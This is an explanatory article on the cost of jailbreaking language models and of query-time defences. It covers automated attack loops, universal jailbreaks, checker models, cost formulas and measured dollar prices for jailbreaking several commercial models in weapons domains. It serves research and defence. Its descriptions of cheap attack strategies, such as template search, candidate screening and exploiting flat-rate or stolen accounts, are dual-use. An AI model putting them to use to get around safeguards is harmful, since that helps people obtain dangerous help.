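# Who pays more compute, the jailbreaker or the defender, and does it matter

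## Jailbreaks, query-time defences and the question of cost

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give help its provider meant it to refuse. Providers train these models to refuse requests such as how to produce a nerve agent or break into a company's network. A jailbreak changes only the input, not the model. The attacker is the user, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the model is handling for somebody else.

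Many providers supplement training with query-time defences, which are safeguards that run extra computation each time the model answers a query. People looking for jailbreaks also use computation, mostly for automated search. A provider deciding how much computation to use on defence therefore needs to know how that amount affects how much an attacker uses.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak safeguards, write the attacker's aim as a search problem. Let P be the prompt, R the model's response and G the harmful goal, and let a judge (a person or another model) decide whether R meets G. The attacker looks for the prompt P that makes

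Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = true]

as large as possible. The formula has a probability in it because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and work the next time. Where a separate safeguard inspects the traffic, the attacker needs two things at once: the safeguard lets the exchange through, and the model still produces the harmful content.

### What an automated attacker does

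Most automated attacks run the same loop. A program sends a prompt to the target model, has a judge score the response, revises the prompt and tries again until an attempt succeeds or the program reaches a set limit. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares very different attacks on one scale by counting the computation that the target, the judge and any model writing the next prompt use in each pass through the loop. Some attacks draw on a stock of known tricks, and some have a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. Others follow the target's gradients (the slopes that training uses to adjust a model), which requires a copy of its parameters (the numbers that make up the model).

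The parameters of ChatGPT and Claude are not public. An attacker on such a model either works through the ordinary interface, seeing only the final text, or prepares a prompt on an open model and hopes it also works on the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the second method by preparing prompts on a model with half a billion parameters and using them on one with 8 billion. The prompts worked on 15% of harmful requests, and further search on the small model did not raise that rate.

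A search for jailbreaks can also work without feedback from the target. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI's test of commercial models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million distinct candidates, which the testers sampled without adapting to the target's answers. They left out attacks that learn from the target, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

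Attacks take people's time as well as computation, and a count of machine operations leaves that time out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated attacks on language models are still slow and need a lot of tuning, and that expert humans routinely do better by trial and error.

### Why a universal jailbreak is worth more than a lucky answer

A single forbidden answer is rarely much use to an attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers a non-expert who wants to carry out a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon. This person needs reliable answers, because they cannot spot wrong ones, and needs more than general knowledge or help with one step. A universal jailbreak meets these needs because it is a single approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a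 domain and draws out specific, detailed answers.

Reuse changes how much compute an attacker needs. If a project takes forty answers, an attacker with single-use jailbreaks has to run forty searches, while an attacker with a universal jailbreak runs one search and then forty ordinary queries. The second attacker can also share the jailbreak with others, who then don't need to search at all. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls such attacks "master keys" and ranks them as the stronger threat because they need so little adaptation between uses.

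The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal is a matter of convention. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten dangerous questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Under a stricter test, which required about the same detail as the unguarded model, nobody got more than six answers, which is short of universal but still a good deal of harmful information.

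Breadth is also one of four axes in the severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic drafted in July 2026. The other three are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to put to use, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Under the draft, assessors may raise the rating of a narrow, unreliable technique if it turns up a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

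### Three families of query-time defence

One defence makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote on the results. The hope is that a jailbreak depends on its exact wording and stops working when the wording changes, while a legitimate question still gets answered.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A provider can let the model write more of it, which gives the model more opportunity to identify the real purpose of a disguised request and check whether its rules permit an answer.

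A checker model is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the prompts, the answers or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The kind that uses the least compute is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger checker. Together they add about 1% to the computation.

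### Counting computation

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Language models handle text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and engineers call the run of a token through the model a forward pass. In a forward pass each parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition per token, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). That gives the rule

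FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

The tokens include those the model reads as well as those it writes, as *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) makes explicit.

A model with 70 billion parameters that reads a 600-token prompt and writes a 400-token answer uses 2 × 70 billion × 1,000, or 140 trillion, FLOPs. A checker with 7 billion parameters that reads the same 1,000 tokens adds 14 trillion. Its overhead, the extra computation as a share of the computation needed to answer without it, is 10%. If the model instead answers five altered copies of the prompt in full, in place of the original, or writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the total is 700 trillion FLOPs, an overhead of 400%.

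The rule is an approximation that omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. Some large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. Attacks that follow gradients also need backward passes, which Ehghaghi and colleagues count as about twice the compute of a forward pass.

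The money, energy and time that a given number of FLOPs requires depend on the hardware and the contract. An attacker who uses an API, the interface through which programs send queries to a model, pays the provider's listed prices. Providers usually charge by the token, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The provider pays to run its chips. The same computation can therefore cost the two sides different amounts, and a provider that charges for reasoning tokens passes part of the cost of longer reasoning on to whoever sent the query, including attackers.

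Waiting time follows FLOPs even more loosely. Five copies can run side by side on separate chips, and the user waits about as long as for one. Reasoning tokens are generated one after another, so when the model in the example writes 4,400 tokens instead of 400, the wait grows roughly elevenfold for the same 700 trillion FLOPs. Wang and colleagues therefore measure delay separately, as the average response time with the safeguard minus the time without it. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the FLOPs they count do not capture memory bandwidth or how much of the work can run in parallel.

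### Success rates, false refusals and adaptive attacks

Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which they work. These two shares can differ widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical-weapons requests and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A tally from Gray Swan's public competitions, which counts each user message as an attempt, shows 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, but about 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) got at least one break.

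Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the success rate of an attack with one try per request should not be compared with that of an attack that kept the best of many tries. They liken this to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. They add that the judge is often a poor measure of what a careful expert would call harmful. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that success rates can hide how much work an attack takes. If one model complies at once and another gives in only on the tenth attempt, a test that allows ten attempts scores both at 100%, although the attacker worked ten times as hard on the second.

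A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everybody, so any claim about its strength should include its false refusal rate, the share of honest requests it blocks. A service with ten million honest queries a day and a false refusal rate of 1% turns away 100,000 of them. Providers sometimes accept such losses on purpose. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" that blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it knowingly sent many legitimate biology users to a less capable model. The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks in Sharma and colleagues' tests also refused far more requests than the version they later built for everyday use.

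A defence's measured success also depends on the attacks used to test it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks on 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One jailbreak defence, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks by one method and 96% by another. The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of old jailbreaks or generic searches that used little compute. Real attackers can study a defence before committing any compute to an attack, so the success rate of adaptive attacks is the right one to plan around.

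### What the two bills leave open

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics chips could beat it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the work factor, an older computer security term for the effort it takes to break a system. They argue that defenders should give up on perfect robustness and try to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have. The evidence so far favours measuring the effort an attack takes, if only because nothing has proved unbreakable. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain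 kinds of request.

The two sides' compute is hard to compare because a defence runs on every query, while an attack runs only when someone attacks. On a service with ten million queries a day, the checker with 10% overhead uses as much compute as a million answers every day, even if no one attacks. An attacker who needs a thousand attempts uses only the compute for those attempts, and a universal jailbreak has to be found only once. The defender uses far more compute on these figures, but the checker might also raise the number of attempts needed from a thousand to a hundred thousand for every attacker at the same time.

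Whether the attacker or the defender is ahead depends on how much more compute a working jailbreak takes for each extra unit the defender uses, and whether that increase is enough to make attackers stop. Comparing the compute used for one attempt with the compute used for one answer does not settle this.

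## A cost model for both sides

A provider pays for a query-time defence on every query, whoever sends it, and loses something more each time the defence turns an honest user away. Over a day or a year,

defender's bill = (benign queries + attack queries) × cost of an answer × overhead + cost of false refusals.

The cost of an answer is what the provider would spend on one query with no defence. The cost of false refusals is the number of benign queries, times the false refusal rate, times the loss from each refusal. That loss is hard to estimate because it includes customers who leave without saying why.

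Suppose a service answers a million benign queries a day at one cent each, for a total of $10,000 a day (all figures are fictitious). A defence with 24% overhead adds $2,400 a day, or $876,000 a year, while one with 1% overhead adds $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. Attack traffic hardly changes either figure, since ten thousand attack queries in a day add $24 to the cost of the heavier defence and $1 to the cost of the lighter one.

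False refusals can cost the provider much more than computation. If the lighter defence wrongly refuses one honest query in a thousand, and each refusal costs the provider 50 cents, the refusals cost $500 a day, five times as much as the computation. This provider would save more by halving its false refusals than by getting the computation for free.

Ignoring false refusals can also make a worse defence look better. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to reason, before each reply, about where the conversation was heading. They also trained a variant with a simpler scoring rule and without practice on harmless questions about sensitive topics. One automated attack worked on 20.8% of harmful requests against the main version and 0.8% against the variant. But on a set of harmless questions that sound risky, the variant refused 36.7%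 and the main version refused 7.0%. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such questions, so a provider would see a lower rate of false refusals, though probably still one high enough to matter.

The overhead needs measuring too, because the number of steps in a defence may not predict it. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that read images, includes an algorithm designed to call the guarded model three times per prompt instead of once. In tests it made 2.21 times as many calls as the simplest setup and took 1.89 times as long. A rival defence that appeared to need less compute made about the same number of calls but took 3.25 times as long, because it gave the model about three times as much text to read.

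### What a jailbreak costs to use

An attacker pays once to find a jailbreak and again each time they use it:

attacker's cost per use = search cost ÷ number of uses + price per attempt × expected attempts.

An attempt is one submission to the service. If the defence runs five altered copies of the prompt, they add to the defender's compute, but the attacker has still made only one attempt.

Suppose each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p is back where they started. The expected number of attempts, E, therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The chance of at least one success within n attempts is one minus the chance that all n fail:

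1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. About half of attackers succeed by their 69th attempt, 63% by their 100th and 95% by their 299th. A defence that lowers p from 10% to 1% multiplies the expected number of attempts by ten. Lowering p again from 1% to 0.1% also multiplies it by ten, even though p falls by less than one percentage point.

If all N attempts in a test fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate p is below about 3/N, not that the attack is impossible. A thousand straight failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.3%, or about one in 333 attempts. Timm and colleagues apply the same rule to candidate jailbreaks to set a minimum on how much searching it would take to break the models they could not.

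The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that all requests are equally hard, which is only roughly true. Miah and colleagues allowed one automated attack up to ten attempts per request. Against the undefended model, it worked on 67.5% of requests within three attempts and 90.8% within ten. Based on the three-attempt rate, the formula predicts 98% within ten. Against the defended model, the attack worked on 11.7% within three attempts and 38.3% within ten, compared with a prediction of 34%. Errors of this size are tolerable over ten attempts, but they could grow much larger over thousands.

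The search cost can be broken down further. Timm and colleagues estimate it as

search cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

The last factor is there because an attacker who wants a universal jailbreak has to check that it works reliably. In their calculation, the attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and extends the test to 103 requests for the rest. If one candidate in ten passes the first stage, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103. For the two models on which they found universal jailbreaks, this screening cut the typical search cost to roughly a sixth and an eighth of the cost without it. The cost of breaking the same defence can therefore vary widely depending on how the attacker screens candidates.

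Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak for the imaginary service costs $300. At one cent per attempt, that pays for 30,000 attempts, enough to test about 1,700 candidates with screening. Suppose also that the finished jailbreak works half the time, so each use takes two attempts on average. An attacker who uses it once pays $300.02, while one who uses it a thousand times pays 32 cents per use, 30 cents for the search and 2 cents for the attempts. Anyone who gets the jailbreak from somebody else pays only 2 cents per use.

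The provider partly controls the number of uses. If it blocks this jailbreak after ten uses, the cost per use is $30.02, almost a hundred times what it would be after a thousand. Quick detection can therefore raise the attacker's cost per use even if the search gets no harder.

### The marginal cost ratio

Cost per success is the attacker's expected spending for one working jailbreak, failed attempts included. The marginal cost ratio is how much this rises for each extra unit the defender spends:

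marginal cost ratio = rise in the attacker's cost per success ÷ rise in the defender's bill.

Suppose a search on the imaginary service costs $3 with no defence and $300 with either defence. Leaving false refusals aside, the lighter defence adds $297 to the attacker's cost for $100 a day, a ratio of 2.97. The heavier one adds the same $297 for $2,400 a day, a ratio of 0.12.

A defence with a ratio below 1 can still be worth the money, because the provider's daily payment raises the cost for every attacker who searches alone, and there may be many of them. If they share one jailbreak, only the person who finds it pays. The ratio is more useful for comparing ways to spend the next dollar. For example, if adding the heavier defence to the lighter one would raise the search cost only from $300 to $400, the extra $2,400 a day has a ratio of 0.04.

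Miah and colleagues measured the attacker's side of this ratio. They calculated the effort per success by dividing the average effort per request by the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, then compared it with the same figure for the undefended model. Across seven automated attacks, their defence multiplied the effort per success by between 3.1 and 122. The 122 is uncertain because it rests on two successes in 120 requests, and a third would have lowered it to about 80. They counted effort in different units for different attacks, such as turns of conversation or rounds of search, so the multiples do not convert directly into money.

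On the defender's side, the same model wrote an average of 251 reasoning tokens per turn in harmless conversations, which took about 4 trillion FLOPs. STAIR, an earlier reasoning defence, wrote 594 tokens per turn and multiplied the attacker's compute by 1.6 to 8.1. It did worse on six of the seven attacks despite using more than twice as much compute on harmless traffic. The two defences were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning length, but it does show that a defence that uses more compute does not necessarily force attackers to use more.

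### Four ways the attacker's cost can grow

A marginal cost ratio describes a single increase in spending. To plan several increases, a provider needs to know how the attacker's cost grows with defensive computation. Let x be the defensive computation per query, with x = 1 at the present level, and suppose for illustration that each success costs the attacker $300 at that level.

| Growth | Attacker's cost | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 8 |
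|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Linear | 300x | $300 | $600 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Polynomial (here x²) | 300x² | $300 | $1,200 | $4,800 | $19,200 |
| Exponential (here tenfold per unit) | 300 × 10^(x − 1) | $300 | $3,000 | $300,000 | $3 billion |

If a jailbreak avoids the defence in a way that more computation does not affect, adding defensive compute does not increase the compute the attacker needs, and the marginal cost ratio is zero. For example, running a checker ten times will not help if it reads only prompts and the harm shows only in the answer.

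The attacker's total computation grows linearly with the defender's if each attempt takes proportionally more computation but is no less likely to work. If doubling the defender's computation doubles both the computation per attempt and the number of attempts needed, the attacker's total grows with the square of the defender's computation, which is one kind of polynomial growth. The exponent can also be less than 1, in which case the attacker's total grows more slowly than the defender's computation.

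The number of attempts a jailbreaker should expect to need grows exponentially with the defender's compute only if each added unit of compute stops a fixed share of the attempts that got past the earlier ones. If every check stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, one check lets through 10%, two let through 1% and three 0.1%, so each new check multiplies the expected number of attempts by ten. This works only if the checks fail independently, and a jailbreak that gets past one check may well get past a similar one.

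How fast the attacker's compute grows with the defender's can differ between attacks on the same models. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three versions of one model family, the largest with about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. A larger model uses more compute for every answer, although its size is not a query-time defence. Between the smallest and largest versions, the compute needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold for a gradient-based attack and 2.8-fold for one that uses ready-made templates. If the growth is polynomial, the exponents are about 1.1 and 0.4. Most of the 20-fold rise must come from running a target about 15 times as large, and only a little from the target being harder to fool.

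On the largest version, the template attack needed about a seventeenth of the compute that the gradient attack did. An attacker who can use either will choose the one that needs less compute, so what matters to a provider is how fast compute grows for the least compute-intensive attack that still works. A defence that makes one compute-intensive attack exponentially harder may not change how much compute attackers use.

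### Why longer keys are a better bargain

In cryptography, defenders do get exponential growth in the attacker's work, for very little extra computation of their own. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated that a company with $300,000 worth of custom chips could find 40-bit keys for about a tenth of a cent each. A 56-bit key would cost $38, and a 75-bit key would cost a much larger operation about $19 million. Encrypting a message with a 128-bit key takes little more computation than encrypting it with a 40-bit key. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), a US government standard, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and even the shortest has about 9 quadrillion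 times as many possible values as a 75-bit key.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the principle of comparing a system's work factor, the effort it takes to break it, with a potential attacker's resources. Its example is a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That might be enough against somebody who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords per second gets through them all in under half a second. In the attacker's formula, the expected number of attempts is the same, but each attempt takes far less effort.

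Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that for many protections, nobody can calculate the work factor. Attackers defeat these protections indirectly, for example by finding a mistake in the implementation, and how long that will take is very hard to estimate. Jailbreaks have the same problem, since there is no list of possible keys to count. Testers can measure how much work known attacks take, but this gives only an upper limit on the work factor, because somebody may find an easier attack. Cryptographers face a milder version of the problem. Blaze and colleagues assumed for their estimates that there were no shortcuts for breaking the ciphers, and noted that cryptographers consider this assumption rash.

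Jailbreakers can learn from failure, which is another reason to doubt that defensive computation works like key length. Blaze and colleagues compare a good cipher to a safe whose lock is so well made that a burglar cannot hear or feel its inner workings. An attacker who tries a wrong key learns nothing about the right one. A jailbreaker can often learn a good deal from a failed attempt, because a half-helpful answer or the wording of a refusal suggests what to change next. Jailbreakers also benefit more from reuse, since a codebreaker can use the same chips again but needs a new search for every key, whereas a universal jailbreak needs no new search for each request. Until somebody measures exponential growth for a particular defence, its provider should plan for slower growth.

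### Who computes and who pays

The provider's chips do much of the computation for an attack, since they process every query the attacker sends to the service. Who pays for that computation depends on how the attacker gets access.

Suppose the imaginary provider charges by usage, sells answers at cost and passes the whole overhead on to whoever sends the query. With the heavier defence, the price of an answer rises from 1 cent to 1.24 cents. Honest customers together pay the extra $2,400 a day, and the provider still bears the cost of false refusals and of any customers who leave over the price. The attacker's price for 30,000 attempts rises from $300 to $372 with the heavier defence, and to $303 with the lighter one. Passing on the overhead is a weak form of linear growth, because it raises the attacker's price by the same percentage as everybody else's. Any larger effect must come from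 a lower chance of success per attempt. Timm and colleagues use API prices in their estimates, so the estimates describe an attacker who pays by usage.

Under a flat subscription, a user pays the same price however much computation they use, up to the usage limit. Suppose the provider also sells a $20 monthly plan with a limit of 1,000 messages a day. An attacker on this plan can make the same 30,000 attempts in thirty days for $20, while the provider spends $300 on answering them and another $72 on the heavier defence. The attacker pays for that overhead only if the provider raises the fee or lowers the limit. The main constraint on the attacker is now time, since the search takes a month.

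On a free tier the attacker doesn't pay even the $20, though the limit is likely to be lower. If the attacker uses a stolen account billed by usage, its owner pays the charges, or the provider does if it refunds them. A higher overhead then raises the victim's bill without charging the attacker anything.

Attackers were using other people's computers long before language models. Blaze and colleagues describe two French graduate students who recovered a 40-bit key used by Netscape, the maker of an early web browser. The search took a few days of idle time on their school's machines and cost them nothing.

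An attacker can also avoid the provider's overhead by searching on an open model and sending only the finished prompt to the target. The search then runs on hardware the attacker owns or rents, and the provider's defence affects the search's cost only if the prompts fail and the attacker has to search again. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a ranking of attacks by FLOPs carries over to dollars, because FLOPs convert to dollars by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract. That holds if the factor is the same for every attack. It can fail when one attack runs on rented chips and another on a free account, since the attack that uses more computation may then cost the attacker less.

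## What an automated jailbreak costs

Researchers have measured the resources an automated jailbreak needs in FLOPs, in dollars, and as a multiple of what the same attack needs against an undefended model. These measurements cover different models and attacks, so they can't be converted into one another. All of them also leave out some of the resources a real attacker would need.

### Computation needed for a 50% success rate

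Ehghaghi and colleagues describe an attack with what they call a risk-compute curve. The attack may make up to n attempts on each harmful request and stops at the first success. As n grows, the curve plots two quantities against each other:

risk = share of requests on which the attack has worked within n attempts

compute = average FLOPs used per request within n attempts.

Suppose each attempt takes 10 trillion FLOPs and the first works on 30% of requests. The first point on the curve is then an average of 10 trillion FLOPs per request and a 30% success rate. The attack makes a second attempt only on the other 70% of requests, which adds 7 trillion FLOPs to the average. If the success rate rises to 51%, the next point is 17 trillion FLOPs and 51%.

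The main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute per request at the first point where the attack has worked on at least half the requests. In the example it is 17 trillion FLOPs. The compute per success is about twice as high, at 17 ÷ 0.51, or 33 trillion FLOPs, because it also includes the compute used on requests where the attack had not worked.

The tests covered ten open models with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. Each attack had up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. One model served only as a target for prompts prepared on another. For the other nine, the compute to 50% risk, in trillions of FLOPs, was:

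| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8B), before instruction training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
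| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 (4B), with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Templates needed the least compute on every model. Where gradient search reached 50%, it needed between 2.4 times as much compute as templates (on the smallest model) and 20 times as much (on the final version of Tulu 3). "Not reached" means only that ten attempts were too few. Gradient search improves a prompt in small steps, so a longer search might well have reached 50%.

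Training can reduce the compute an attacker needs as well as increase it. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after training on example answers, and the two later stages of training halved the compute needed to break it with templates. Extra safety training made Qwen3 somewhat harder to break with templates or rewriting but much easier to break with gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas gradient search finds odd strings of text unlike anything in that training.

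The compute needed for a jailbreak also depends on the subject of the request. On the safety-trained Qwen3, templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests. A provider worried mainly about cybercrime would therefore overestimate its protection if it relied on an average over all requests.

### How much of the compute is the judge

These totals include the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. Ehghaghi and colleagues give its average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By the rule of two FLOPs per parameter per token, judging one attempt takes about 32 trillion FLOPs. But 11 of the 24 totals in the table are smaller than that, even though each should include at least one judged attempt.

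An appendix partly explains this. The program cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500 before the judge reads them. At about four characters per token, the two come to at most 625 tokens. The judge's instructions add perhaps 300 more, and processing all of it takes about 15 trillion FLOPs. Four of the totals are still too small to match. They would fit an average of around 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, so the stated lengths may be in characters rather than tokens. Until somebody resolves this, the totals are safer to use as comparisons than as exact amounts.

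The compute that templates needed rose only 2.8-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, partly because the judge also uses compute and stays the same size when the target grows. An answer from the smallest model takes at most about 0.3 trillion FLOPs, so the judge accounts for more than nine-tenths of the 8.2 trillion that templates needed there. An attacker who read the answers personally would need far less compute on the smallest model, and that compute would grow at least roughly in proportion to the target's size.

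The success rates are better evidence that a model's size offers little protection against templates. After ten attempts, templates had worked on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% of requests to the largest. The success rate for gradient search fell further, from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest.

All these attacks are cheap. On a single data-centre graphics chip, running through the 200 requests took up to an hour with templates or rewriting and 3 to 10 hours with gradient search. The longest run used 3 minutes of chip time per request, which would cost 5 cents at a hypothetical rental price of $1 an hour. At these prices, a 20-fold difference in compute matters little to an attacker, though it could matter a lot on a model hundreds of times larger.

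### How FAR.AI arrives at a price in dollars

The search-cost formula given earlier has three factors: price per attempt, candidates tried and attempts per candidate. Timm and colleagues add a correction for candidates that resemble each other.

The price of an attempt depends on how many tokens it uses and what the provider charges for them. In the published results, the testers spent about $3,650 on random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tried each of 1,000 candidates on 40 requests, then tested the more promising ones further, so they made at least 40,000 attempts per model. An attempt therefore cost, on average, at most about 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini.

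The number of candidates tried depends on how many in the pool are likely to pass both the quick screening and the full test:

candidates tried ≈ candidates in the pool ÷ sum of their chances of passing.

If the chances of success in a pool of 1,000 candidates add up to 10, the attacker can expect to try about 100 to find one that succeeds. Timm and colleagues discount unreliable candidates before estimating their chances in the full test. A candidate that works on half of requests or fewer gets no credit, and one that works on at least 90% is treated as fully reliable.

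The number of attempts per candidate depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. The full test uses 103 attempts because that is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. It accepts the weaker one at most 5% of the time and the stronger one 80% of the time. Telling 80% from 75% with the same confidence would take 441 attempts, and telling 95% from 75% only 21. An attacker who doesn't mind some unreliability can therefore save a lot of money.

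The correction for near-duplicates starts from the building blocks that make up each candidate. The overlap between two candidates is the number of blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the pair, ignoring any that every candidate contains. If k working candidates are equally reliable and every pair has overlap r, the correction multiplies the estimated cost by

1 + (k − 1)r.

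For ten working candidates, the multiplier is 1 if none overlap, 4 if every pair has an overlap of one third, and 10 if all ten are identical.

This correction is easier to justify for the provider than for the attacker. A provider may be able to block ten variants of one trick with a single fix. But if ten candidates in a pool of 1,000 work, an attacker who picks at random needs to try roughly 100 to find one that works, whether or not the ten are alike, so the correction overstates the compute that attacker needs.

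### What FAR.AI found

Random search turned up 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which worked in at least one of five domains. Dividing the money spent by the number found gives $58 and $278 per jailbreak. Nobody found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fuller formula gives these estimates for finding one universal jailbreak in a particular domain:

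| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

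The choice of calculation can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of jailbreaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, its lowest in any domain. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. A likely reason is that the simple average counts near-duplicates and barely reliable jailbreaks in full, and many of the cyber jailbreaks were one or the other. The models rank in the same order under both calculations.

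Biology was the only domain in which random search found no jailbreak for any of the four models. Providers also blocked the most requests there before the model began to answer. When the testers made direct requests, without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% in biology at this stage and under 3% in every other domain. For Grok, the figures were at least 80% in biology and at most 39% elsewhere. This suggests that a separate check on requests can greatly increase the compute needed to break a weak model, although the test did not isolate the check's effect. Random search also failed against GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry, where its provider blocked under 3% of direct requests before the model answered.

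The $14,200 floor depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on how strong the models are. With no successes, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three and assume the chances of passing add up to 3. Testing ten times as many candidates without a success would have raised the floor about tenfold for the same models. The floor is the same wherever nothing worked, so it cannot show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

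The floor may also be too high for an attacker who screens candidates. Timm and colleagues give $14,200 both for that attacker and for one who runs the full test on every candidate. But by their formula, dropping each failed candidate after 8 attempts instead of 103 should cut the cost to about a thirteenth, or $1,100. Claude and GPT would still cost more to break than Grok, but 5 to 11 times Grok's estimates instead of 69 to 139 times. There is good evidence that these models are harder to break, but weaker evidence for a hundredfold difference in price.

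Expertise changed the results more than any detail of the formula. One experienced tester assembled 500 candidates from the same building blocks, without tailoring them to any particular model. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% in the random search. Somebody with this skill could expect to succeed within two or three candidates. Fully testing each candidate costs about $10, at 9 to 13 cents per attempt.

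The automated judges missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed, and wrongly counted 2% of failures as successes. So some working jailbreaks probably went uncounted, which would make the estimated prices too high.

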